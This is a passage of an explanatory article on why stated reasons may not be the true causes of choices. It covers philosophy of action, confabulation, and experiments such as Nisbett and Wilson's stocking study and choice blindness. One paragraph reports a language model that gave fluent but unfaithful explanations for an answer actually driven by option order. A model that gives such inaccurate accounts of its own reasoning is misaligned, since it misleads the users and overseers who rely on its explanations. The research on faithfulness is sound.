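# Accurate and plausible self-explanations: when a stated reason is not the true cause of a choice

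## What is the difference between an accurate reason and a plausible one?

A self-explanation is someone's account of why they chose, judged or acted as they did. Listeners mostly accept these accounts because they assume that people know best why they made a choice. Psychologists and philosophers have doubted that assumption for decades. A person can sincerely give a reason that sounds sensible but had nothing to do with the choice. The same problem now arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write out reasons for their answers on request. Those reasons usually read well, but they may not describe how the program reached its answer.

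### Having a reason and acting for it

The American philosopher Donald Davidson drew the basic distinction in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In the version that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a reason for acting has two parts: a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty, or anything else that inclines a person towards actions of some kind) and a belief that the action is of that kind. A man might want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, yet not be exercising in order to lose weight. Perhaps a friend dragged him to the gym, and his desire and belief played no part. Davidson argued that the man exercised because he wanted to lose weight only if that desire and belief caused him to exercise.

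Many philosophers of the time disagreed. They held that giving someone's reason means redescribing the act so that it fits a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm. Once we learn that he is approaching a turn and knows he ought to signal, we see the movement as signalling, and we seem to need no talk of causes. Davidson replied that the driver may have had a reason to signal, but this doesn't show that he raised his arm for that reason. He might have been waving to someone. The chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again.

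Here, a true cause of a choice is a factor such that changing it would have made the choice different or less likely. A reason someone acted for must be more than a true cause. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes a later example of Davidson's that illustrates this. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Without the desire he would have held on, so the desire was a true cause. But he never chose to let go, so he did not let go for that reason.

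Someone who asks "why did you do it?" may want to know what caused the act, what the person thought counted in its favour, or what would in fact justify it. English uses "reason" for all three. *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them using Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Othello thinks her infidelity counts in favour of killing her, and his belief in it explains why he does so, but nothing justifies the killing. The entry also describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may be a good idea because it will reduce child obesity, but the ministers pass it because some of them own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. A minister who cites obesity gives a good reason for the tax but an inaccurate account of the decision.

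Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks that psychologists far too easily confuse the cause of an action with the consideration that the person took to favour it. BSE, or mad cow disease, can be the reason for a cow's death, but it can't be the cow's reason for dying. In the same way, the colour of the packaging may be the reason a shopper chooses a product without being *her* reason for choosing it. Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, who believes that he marks essays on merit but whose marks rise and fall with his temper. His bad mood explains why a reference struck him as pedestrian, but he acted on the pedestrian reference, and Sandis objects to calling the mood his "real reason".

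This seems right as a point about the phrase, but it doesn't much help a student who wants to know why her essay got a poor mark. If the mood made the difference, an account that leaves it out doesn't answer her question.

### Faithful and plausible

A self-explanation, whether from a person or a machine, is faithful if it correctly states what produced the choice, and plausible if a listener finds it convincing. Researchers on language models use the same terms. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a model's explanation as faithful when it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible when it coheres with human reasoning.

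Either property can occur without the other. For example, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings and attributed their preference to quality.

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A shopper picks a nightgown for its softness and says so. | A shopper picks the stockings on the right because they are on the right, and says so. |
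| **Unfaithful** | A shopper picks the stockings on the right because of where they lie, and says that they were the softest. | A shopper picks the stockings on the right because of where they lie, and says that she did it because it was Tuesday. |

The top right-hand cell is the difficult case, because an accurate reason can sound implausible. Hardly anyone would believe a shopper who said she judged the quality of stockings by their position on a table. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, observes that an explanation based on softness or colour sounds more believable than the accurate one, particularly to people who think of themselves as competent choosers. In cases like this, a listener who judges explanations by how sensible they sound will reject the accurate one and accept the invented one.

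### Confabulation, lies and honest mistakes

Such inventions are called confabulations when people offer them sincerely. The term was originally clinical. Bortolotti describes Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He knows that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been over thirty years. Asked how he could have four children by now, he answers, falsely, that they were adopted. Henry believes what he says, so he isn't lying. He has filled a gap with something that fits what he still knows.

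Healthy people do a milder version of this when they explain their choices. Bortolotti gives two necessary conditions. The person does not know some of the key factors that produced the choice, and makes a causal claim about it that is ill-grounded, meaning that the relevant evidence does not support it. Often the person also forms further unsupported beliefs, for example that one of four identical pairs of stockings is softer than the rest. A liar, by contrast, knows that what he reports is untrue or ill-grounded.

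Some definitions require a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti drops that requirement, because someone with no access to the evidence may still say something true by accident. Murray and Finocchiaro make the same point in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* using Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a relative. If an impostor really had replaced the relative, the patient would still be confabulating, because he would have no evidence of the switch.

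Reasons for choices work the same way. A man takes a window seat without thinking and, when a friend asks why, says he likes the light. He is guessing from what people generally like about window seats. If the light did draw him there, his explanation is faithful, but it is still a confabulation because he guessed it. He was right by luck, so the accuracy of this explanation is no reason to trust his next one.

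How much people are to blame for confabulating is less settled. Murray and Finocchiaro set out William Hirstein's influential definition, which has six conditions: the person makes a claim, believes it, and is confident of it; the thought is ill-grounded; the person does not know that it is; and the person *should* know. Hirstein means "should" as in "a working car should move". Murray and Finocchiaro object that the last condition makes confabulation a malfunction by definition. Their objection looks sound for everyday cases, since it is hard to see what faculty has broken down in a shopper who fails to notice that an item's position on the right-hand side of a table influenced their choice.

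"Rationalization" has two senses. Davidson uses the word neutrally, for any explanation of an action by the agent's reasons, including true ones. In the more familiar sense, to rationalize is to find, after an act, beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. Rationalization overlaps with confabulation, but Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, argues that confabulators mainly try to explain themselves, while rationalizers mainly try to justify themselves.

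Jefferson gives the example of a person who walks past a beggar in icy rain and then sees a friend stop and give him money. Stung by the contrast, the first person thinks, "He would only have spent it on drugs." She could use that thought purely as a defence, while admitting that she gave nothing because she was cold and her wallet was hard to reach. She would then be rationalizing without making a false claim about her motives. This takes unusual detachment, because she has to concede that she did the right thing by accident. More commonly, Jefferson suggests, people present the defence as the motive they had at the time, and then the rationalization may also be a confabulation.

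### Three people and one sentence

Bortolotti illustrates the differences with three imaginary shoppers. Each chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest.

Sylvia chose the right-hand pair of stockings because she believed it was the brightest. She was honestly mistaken about the stockings, but her explanation of the choice is faithful, so she has not confabulated.

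Roberto chose the pair of stockings because of its position, but he doesn't know that. His explanation is wrong about the cause, and while giving it he also comes to believe, falsely, that the stockings on the right are brighter.

Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice rather than to say what caused it. She mentions brightness because it is a good reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another. Her justification still fails, because these stockings were no brighter than the others.

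Bortolotti adds a fourth shopper, Freya, who chooses between nightgowns that actually differ. Position determines her choice, as it did Roberto's, but she says she chose hers because it was softer. It is softer, so a listener could confirm everything she says about the nightgown without discovering that its softness was not why she chose it.

Bortolotti takes Roberto to be the most plausible model of the real participants in the stocking experiment, without ruling out the others. Sandis leans towards Sylvia. On his reading, the position of the stockings explains why people thought them smoother, and that belief was their own reason for choosing. Shuffling the stockings would not settle the dispute. Position may have produced Sylvia's impression of brightness, as Bortolotti allows, and if so, Sylvia and Roberto would both switch to a different pair. A better test would be to leave the stockings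 in place and correct the belief, for example by putting all four pairs under a strong lamp before anyone chooses. Sylvia would then lose her reason for taking the right-hand pair, but Roberto would still take it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The lamp is an example of a counterfactual test, in which we change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the choice changes. In practice, the test matters most in hiring. In another of Bortolotti's cases, a company director prefers Tim to Arya and says that Tim was more confident at interview and had more relevant experience. In fact, the two performed equally well and had equal experience, and the director chose Tim because of an implicit bias she does not know she has.

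One could test whether sex caused the rejection by changing the candidate's sex in Arya's file, leaving every qualification as it was, and showing the file to the director again. If she hires the candidate this time, sex was a true cause of the rejection, whatever she says about confidence. Murray and Finocchiaro cite studies that did something similar with race, in which evaluators who saw identical résumés preferred the ones with white-sounding names. They expect that such evaluators, if asked, would point to small differences in qualifications, even though there were none.

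A director who has already read a file can't judge it afresh, so an experimenter would normally send one version to some evaluators and the other version to others, then compare how often each group says yes. This can show that sex matters across the group, but not which particular rejections were due to it. A positive result also doesn't prove that the stated reason had no effect. The director may hear the same answers as more confident when a man gives them. Sex and apparent confidence would then both be true causes, with sex acting through apparent confidence, much as Professor Moody's temper acted through his view of the essay. To find out whether this happened, the experimenter has to vary the stated reason as well.

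Some of this is easier with a language model, because a researcher can ask it the same question twice and change one detail. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. With "plausible" as option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

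The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose a director rejects all women and also anyone without a certain certificate, and Arya is a woman without the certificate. The director would still reject her if she were a man without the certificate or a woman with it, so someone who tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Varying both factors together reveals the pattern, because a man with the certificate gets through. But the experimenter learns only that either factor would have been enough, not which one actually led to the director's decision. An example of Davidson's can take the same form. You poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and Davidson remarks that you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. If each motive was strong enough on its own, removing either one would still leave Charles poisoned,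 so the test cannot show whether you acted from kindness, malice or both.

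## What did the classic experiments show about people who explain their choices?

In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, tested everyday self-explanations in this way. They changed one detail of a situation, measured whether it affected people's choices or judgments, and then asked those people what had influenced them. From a series of their own small studies and a review of older experiments, they concluded that people often can't report what caused their judgments, but answer the question anyway.

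### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the breakdown by position that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. From left to right, the pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments.

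They also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. The task was to tie the cords together, but they hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. Maier then asked for a different way, and most got stuck. After several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, people typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other cord.

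Maier asked participants how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the cord that Maier had set moving, and it isn't clear that even they had noticed its effect. Maier had first given some participants a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found helped no one. All of those participants credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

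In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring to mind Tide, an American brand. Across eight such cues, the average share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

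People could even get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic in one version and rigid and distrustful in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the friendly teacher found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Those who saw the cold teacher said that his irritating features had made them dislike him. They denied that their dislike had affected how they saw his features, but the experiment showed that it had.

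In other studies, people made the opposite mistake and credited something that made no difference. In one, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Cutting the passage had no detectable effect on how moved readers said they were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

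### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed one explanation for all these mistakes. When someone asks what influenced us, we judge how plausible it is that something like that would have such an effect, rather than consulting a memory of the process that produced the choice. We base this judgment on theories that we mostly share with the people around us. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping the car because the light is changing. Others are assumptions we absorb from our culture, patterns we think we have noticed in ourselves, or loose associations between ideas. For example, the knit of a stocking seems a likely reason for preferring it, unlike its place on a table.

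Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties and come up with a sensible answer, then only needed to check that the guests didn't include anyone he strongly disliked. Except for that check, an outsider could have reached the same explanation in the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson still accept that people know their own sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know their emotions and plans better than observers do. They also expect stated reasons to be right quite often. If a stranger hits a man, for example, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. On their theory, he is right because the true cause was hard to miss and is also the obvious explanation. They expect people to give wrong reasons when the true cause is easy to overlook or seems too trivial to matter, or when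 a more plausible cause is available.

If the theory is correct, someone who took no part in the experiment but shares the participants' assumptions should explain the results as well as they do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file made clear that she was attractive, whether it mentioned a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients the applicant would be, then said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would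 affect how much they liked her.

The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
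| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because our culture is fairly clear about what should count as a sign of intelligence. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports bore little relation to the true effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a report shows that someone is aware of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

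### Objections

We can't infer from these studies how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they chose badly, since most of the details they expected to matter made no difference and many they expected not to matter had an effect. Even without this selection, a few studies of stockings and detergents would be a poor guide to decisions that people have thought hard about. Later researchers have measured accuracy more directly.

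A second difficulty, which Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in a 1978 reply, is that these experiments detect effects across a group, and no participant can see the other participants' choices. In the stocking study, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair if position had made no difference. Position needed to change only 11 people's choices to produce the actual figures, so the other 41 may have been right when they denied that it had affected them. In the detergent study, about half of the students who gave an expected answer after seeing the cue would have given it anyway, so a student who explained that he said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been telling the truth.

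Still, if virtually everyone denies an influence that affected at least 11 people, some of those denials are false. In the detergent study, when Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each expected answer, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had probably influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence that did exist, and for others, far more students reported one than the cue had probably affected. The reports were therefore inaccurate as a group, although we can't tell which students were mistaken.

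Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. They reanalysed the data from the job application study and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. The original correlations are fragile because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, and averages can hide a lot of individual accuracy. Smith and Miller thought it would be more productive to study when people have access to their mental processes than to argue over whether they have any.

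The comparison with observers has its own weakness. A bystander could easily guess why a man dislikes the stranger who hit him, but this doesn't show that the man was guessing too. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that relying on the resemblance between participants' and observers' explanations confounds the test. They also argued that the data are undermined by demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter wants or expects to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and readers of Updike may have felt that they were supposed to find the extra passage moving.

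By the late 1980s the debate had stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote the psychologist Peter White, who judged that the original proposal was untestable as things stood. Nobody had clearly distinguished mental processes from their products, and researchers could not assume that an accurate report came from introspection or that an inaccurate one showed its absence. White thought that refining the experiments further would probably be pointless.

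In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that a fair test of awareness has to ask about whatever actually drove the decision. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches her preference to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. If the stockings are identical, she will tend to finish on the right, even though she has been thinking only about quality. Nisbett and Wilson themselves similarly suspected that people had brought along the habit of shopping around before settling on a choice. If so, "I compared the quality" is an accurate account of what the shopper did, even though a different arrangement on the table might have changed the result.

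*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It also objects to equating introspection with reasoning about a choice or thinking back to it. On this view, the stocking study showed that most shoppers did not know what had caused their decisions, but it did not test whether they could observe themselves deciding.

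This is a good defence of introspection, but it does little to support the shopper's explanation. Like Professor Moody's account of his marking, her explanation may describe her deliberation perfectly and still omit the factor that determined her choice.

### Were the hidden causes real?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the factor people failed to mention affected their choices. If it didn't, people were right to leave it out.

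One of Nisbett and Wilson's own examples of failed self-knowledge is doubtful. Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo and told some of them that it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. These people reported getting to sleep 28% faster. The theory was that they blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of their worries, and so worried less. In interviews they gave other reasons, for example that an exam had gone well and they could now relax, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. But when Kellogg and Baron repeated the experiment in 1975, they reported "a reversal of Storms and Nisbett's findings" in the title of their paper. If the pill didn't help anyone sleep, the insomniac who credited his exam may have been right.

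The effect of position on people's choices varies across studies. Nakajima and colleagues review some in which people favoured the right, some in which they favoured the middle, and some in which position made no difference. One repetition of the stocking study gave mixed results, and another, using athletic socks, found the effect only when people were in a hurry. In Californian supermarkets that stocked a product in three identical rows, shoppers took 52% of the items from the middle row.

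In Nakajima and colleagues' own studies in Japan, people tended to choose items on the right. Diners at a university cafeteria took an estimated 129 pairs of chopsticks on average from each right-hand bin, compared with 86 from the middle and 66 from the left. The tendency was much weaker in supermarkets. Where a product filled two identical rows, shoppers took 738 items from the right and 620 from the left.

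Nakajima and colleagues suspect the cause in cases like these is which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two others put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led people to reach for goods with the other hand without realizing why. People using their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right of the shelf, and people using their left hand took 63% from the far left. Hand use may not explain the stocking study, in which people judged quality and announced a choice. But the experiment does mean that a shopper who knew she preferred things on the right might still not know why.

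Later research has confirmed some hidden causes of people's choices. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants about this influence in every way they could think of, but the participants kept saying that the other people had made no difference. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of experiments in *The bystander-effect* and confirmed that bystanders reduce helping overall, though less in dangerous emergencies. Some of the participants who denied this influence must have been wrong.

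The evidence on disgust is much weaker. Several well-known experiments suggested that a bad smell or a dirty room makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly without knowing it. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 studies and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

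Later experiments have also cast doubt on behavioural priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to change what people do. In the best-known example, from 1996, students who had worked with words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?* (2012), timing the walkers with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, the students did slow down when the experimenters expected them to.

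These failures are part of a wider problem. Replication Index, a blog critical of the field, notes that only a quarter of the social psychology experiments in a large 2015 replication project gave the same result. It also reports that Nisbett blamed the replications. That figure doesn't show whether any particular hidden cause is real, so each has to be judged on its own evidence. If that evidence doesn't hold up, a participant's own explanation might still be wrong, but the experiment no longer gives us a reason to think so.

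### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that doesn't depend on any hidden cause. The experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women's faces and asks which is more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then hands over a photograph and asks the participant to explain the choice. Usually it is the chosen photograph, but on a few of these trials the experimenter uses a double-card trick to hand over the other one. The researchers record whether the participant objects, and in an interview at the end they check again whether the participant noticed the swap. They call a failure to notice "choice blindness".

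*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports that participants in the 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues saw 15 pairs of faces, with swaps on three of them, and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues put the total at no more than 26% when they include swaps that participants mentioned in the later interview.

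Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations for the swapped faces and their explanations for faces they had actually chosen. The raters didn't know which explanations were which. Johansson and his colleagues had expected the explanations for swapped faces to show less of all three, since people were defending a face they had turned down.

The team then collected a larger set of explanations from 80 new participants, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. This left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. In half of the study, the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer answers would reveal a difference. The researchers compared the explanations using word counts and a statistical method that measures how similar texts are in meaning, and again found very few differences. One participant,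 holding a photograph they had rejected, said "there's much more spark in her eyes".

If an explanation cites a feature that only the rejected face had, it can't be the reason for the original choice. Many explanations were vaguer, though, and someone who said "I like big eyes" may have been reporting a real preference that the chosen face also satisfied. The explanations people gave after a swap resembled those they gave without one, so a listener can't tell from the wording alone whether a stated reason is the real one. But this resemblance doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nothing has been swapped, because true and false statements can sound alike.

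People also often fail to notice when their recorded political opinions have been changed. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, sent magicians onto the streets of Buenos Aires just before the 2015 presidential election. Fifty-six people marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. Meanwhile, the magician secretly filled in another copy with some of their answers reversed, then asked them to justify answers on that copy. They noticed 40% of the reversed answers they were asked to justify. When they noticed one, they assumed they had made a mistake, and none suspected a trick.

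In a larger online version, people did not correct 55% of the 4,848 altered answers when they had the chance. But they were less confident in altered answers, even the ones they left uncorrected, than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people can detect a change without being aware of it. Another possibility is that the altered answers always sat close to the middle of the scale, where people might feel less sure anyway.

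### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Sagana and colleagues tested whether people who take a false outcome for their own choice also remember it that way. They had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The computer then showed participants their ratings again and asked them to justify ten, three of which it had changed by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes (40.5%).

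After some questionnaires, the researchers told participants that they had altered some ratings, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ratings. People gave the false rating in only 2.7% of the altered cases. That is about seven cases, so people gave the false rating for less than 5% of the changes they had missed. Participants gave their exact original rating 47% of the time and came within one point of it 85% of the time. Those who had missed a change recalled the original about as well as those who had noticed it.

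People's memories shifted slightly toward the false ratings, and other experiments have found that swapped choices can change later preferences. Participants may also have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their original ratings. Either way, most people who had just justified a false rating returned to something close to their own view once they knew about the tampering. They had not lost their original opinion, even if they failed to use it when checking the rating in front of them.

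Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In two computer experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 chose between black-and-white faces. The researchers made eight swaps per participant. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice, while a camera measured the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

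Participants objected to 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. Of the swaps they had not objected to, they later identified 83% of those with photographs but only 29% of those with faces. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they had objected.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These people knew they hadn't chosen the picture and were playing along with what they took to be the task, so they were not confabulating in the sense used here.

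It is uncertain how far this undermines the earlier results. The 2005 study used sleight of hand, which is more convincing than a computer that shows the wrong picture, and its participants spotted far fewer swaps at the time. But Grassi and colleagues point out that objecting in person means questioning the experimenter's honesty, which many people would rather avoid. The original researchers did ask about the swaps afterwards, but in an interview, and unfamiliar faces are hard to remember.

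The new evidence also has weaknesses. People who have just learned about the trick may work out which pairs were swapped, even if they didn't notice at the time. With faces, participants also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unswapped pairs, so some of the 29% was probably luck. Pupils can also widen at something odd before the person works out what it is, or even if the person never does.

The best remaining candidates for choice blindness are the swaps that people neither objected to at the time nor identified later. These made up 7% of the swaps with photographs and 26% of those with faces. People may have noticed some of these swaps and then forgotten them. With faces, people's pupils widened even on these trials.

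## How often do people know why they chose?

The stocking and choice blindness experiments showed that people can give wrong reasons for their choices, but they weren't designed to measure how well people understand their ordinary choices, which usually depend on several factors. Someone choosing a flat may care about its size, the noise and the kitchen, and to explain her choice well she has to say how much each one mattered. Psychologists can check her explanation if they watch her make many such choices.

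### Working out what counted

Suppose Anna chooses between pairs of flats, each with a score from 0 to 10 for size, quiet and kitchen. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The simplest theory is that she gives each attribute a weight, multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and takes the flat with the higher total:

value = (size weight × size) + (quiet weight × quiet) + (kitchen weight × kitchen)

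Her choices then limit what the weights can be. Of two flats with equally good kitchens, one is three points larger and the other is four points quieter. Anna takes the larger one, so a point of size is worth more to her than 1.33 points of quiet. When the difference in size shrinks to two points, she takes the quieter flat, so a point of size is worth less than two points of quiet. She also prefers one extra point of quiet to four extra points of kitchen. Weights of 0.8 for size, 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen fit all three choices, and further choices would narrow the possibilities.

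Real people are less consistent, especially when two options are almost equally good. Researchers allow for this by treating each choice as a matter of probability. If the totals for two flats are V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub>, the chance that Anna picks flat A is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where β is large for someone who nearly always takes the better flat and zero for someone who picks at random. The researchers then look for the weights that best account for all her choices. These are called the fitted weights.

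Now we can ask Anna how much each attribute counted. We also ask Ben, who made the same choices and so has the same fitted weights.

| | Fitted weight | Anna's report | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| Average error | | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ben says he mainly wanted somewhere quiet. That sounds as sensible as Anna's answer, and quiet did affect his choice, but size mattered more. This mistake lowers the correlation between his reported weights and the fitted ones. However, the correlation doesn't reflect errors of scale. Someone who reported exactly half of each fitted weight would still get a perfect 1, so it helps to look at the average error as well.

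This method comes from older studies of how experts and other judges combine information, and researchers have since used it on language models. Many people take shortcuts, such as deciding on size alone, but the versions psychologists used in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs every factor and adds up the results. If researchers fit the wrong kind of rule to someone's choices, they may get the weights wrong and then mark an accurate report as a mistake.

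### Homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) allowed for the possibility that people take shortcuts when they choose. Its five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, recruited online to match the population in age, race and gender. In three of the studies, 723 people made choices, two about imaginary homes to rent and one about real films. To give people in the film study a reason to choose carefully, the researchers made them watch the trailer of one film they had picked. In the other two studies, 421 observers tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

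Each chooser made 100 choices between two options. A table showed how the options compared on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for the films. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before choosing. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said whether they had used them: deciding on a single attribute, treating every attribute they considered as equally important, and noting which option was better on an attribute without considering by how much. Together these shortcuts allow six ways of choosing, including the full method of weighing and adding. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used the full method. When they tested their procedure on simulated choosers, whose weights and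 methods they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and usually identified the right method.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

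About half of the people in the home studies apparently decided on one attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Only 15% decided this way with films. The second row leaves these people out, and its figures are slightly lower but still high. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, which suggests that people knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

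People were worse at reporting how they had turned these weights into a decision. They did far better than the roughly 17% accuracy expected from guessing among the six methods, but more than half still got at least one shortcut wrong.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three scientists, and senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. Their field had underestimated how well people know what they care about, at least in a task like this one. The scientists were right about the method, expecting 36% of people to name it correctly.

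Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, because each person's correlation was calculated from only nine weights. The researchers tried to explain the rest with tests of attention and reasoning, questions about people's experience of choosing homes or films, and questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves. None of these reliably predicted accuracy. Someone who feels that she knows her own mind may well be right about her choices, but the feeling isn't evidence that she is.

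### What the observers missed

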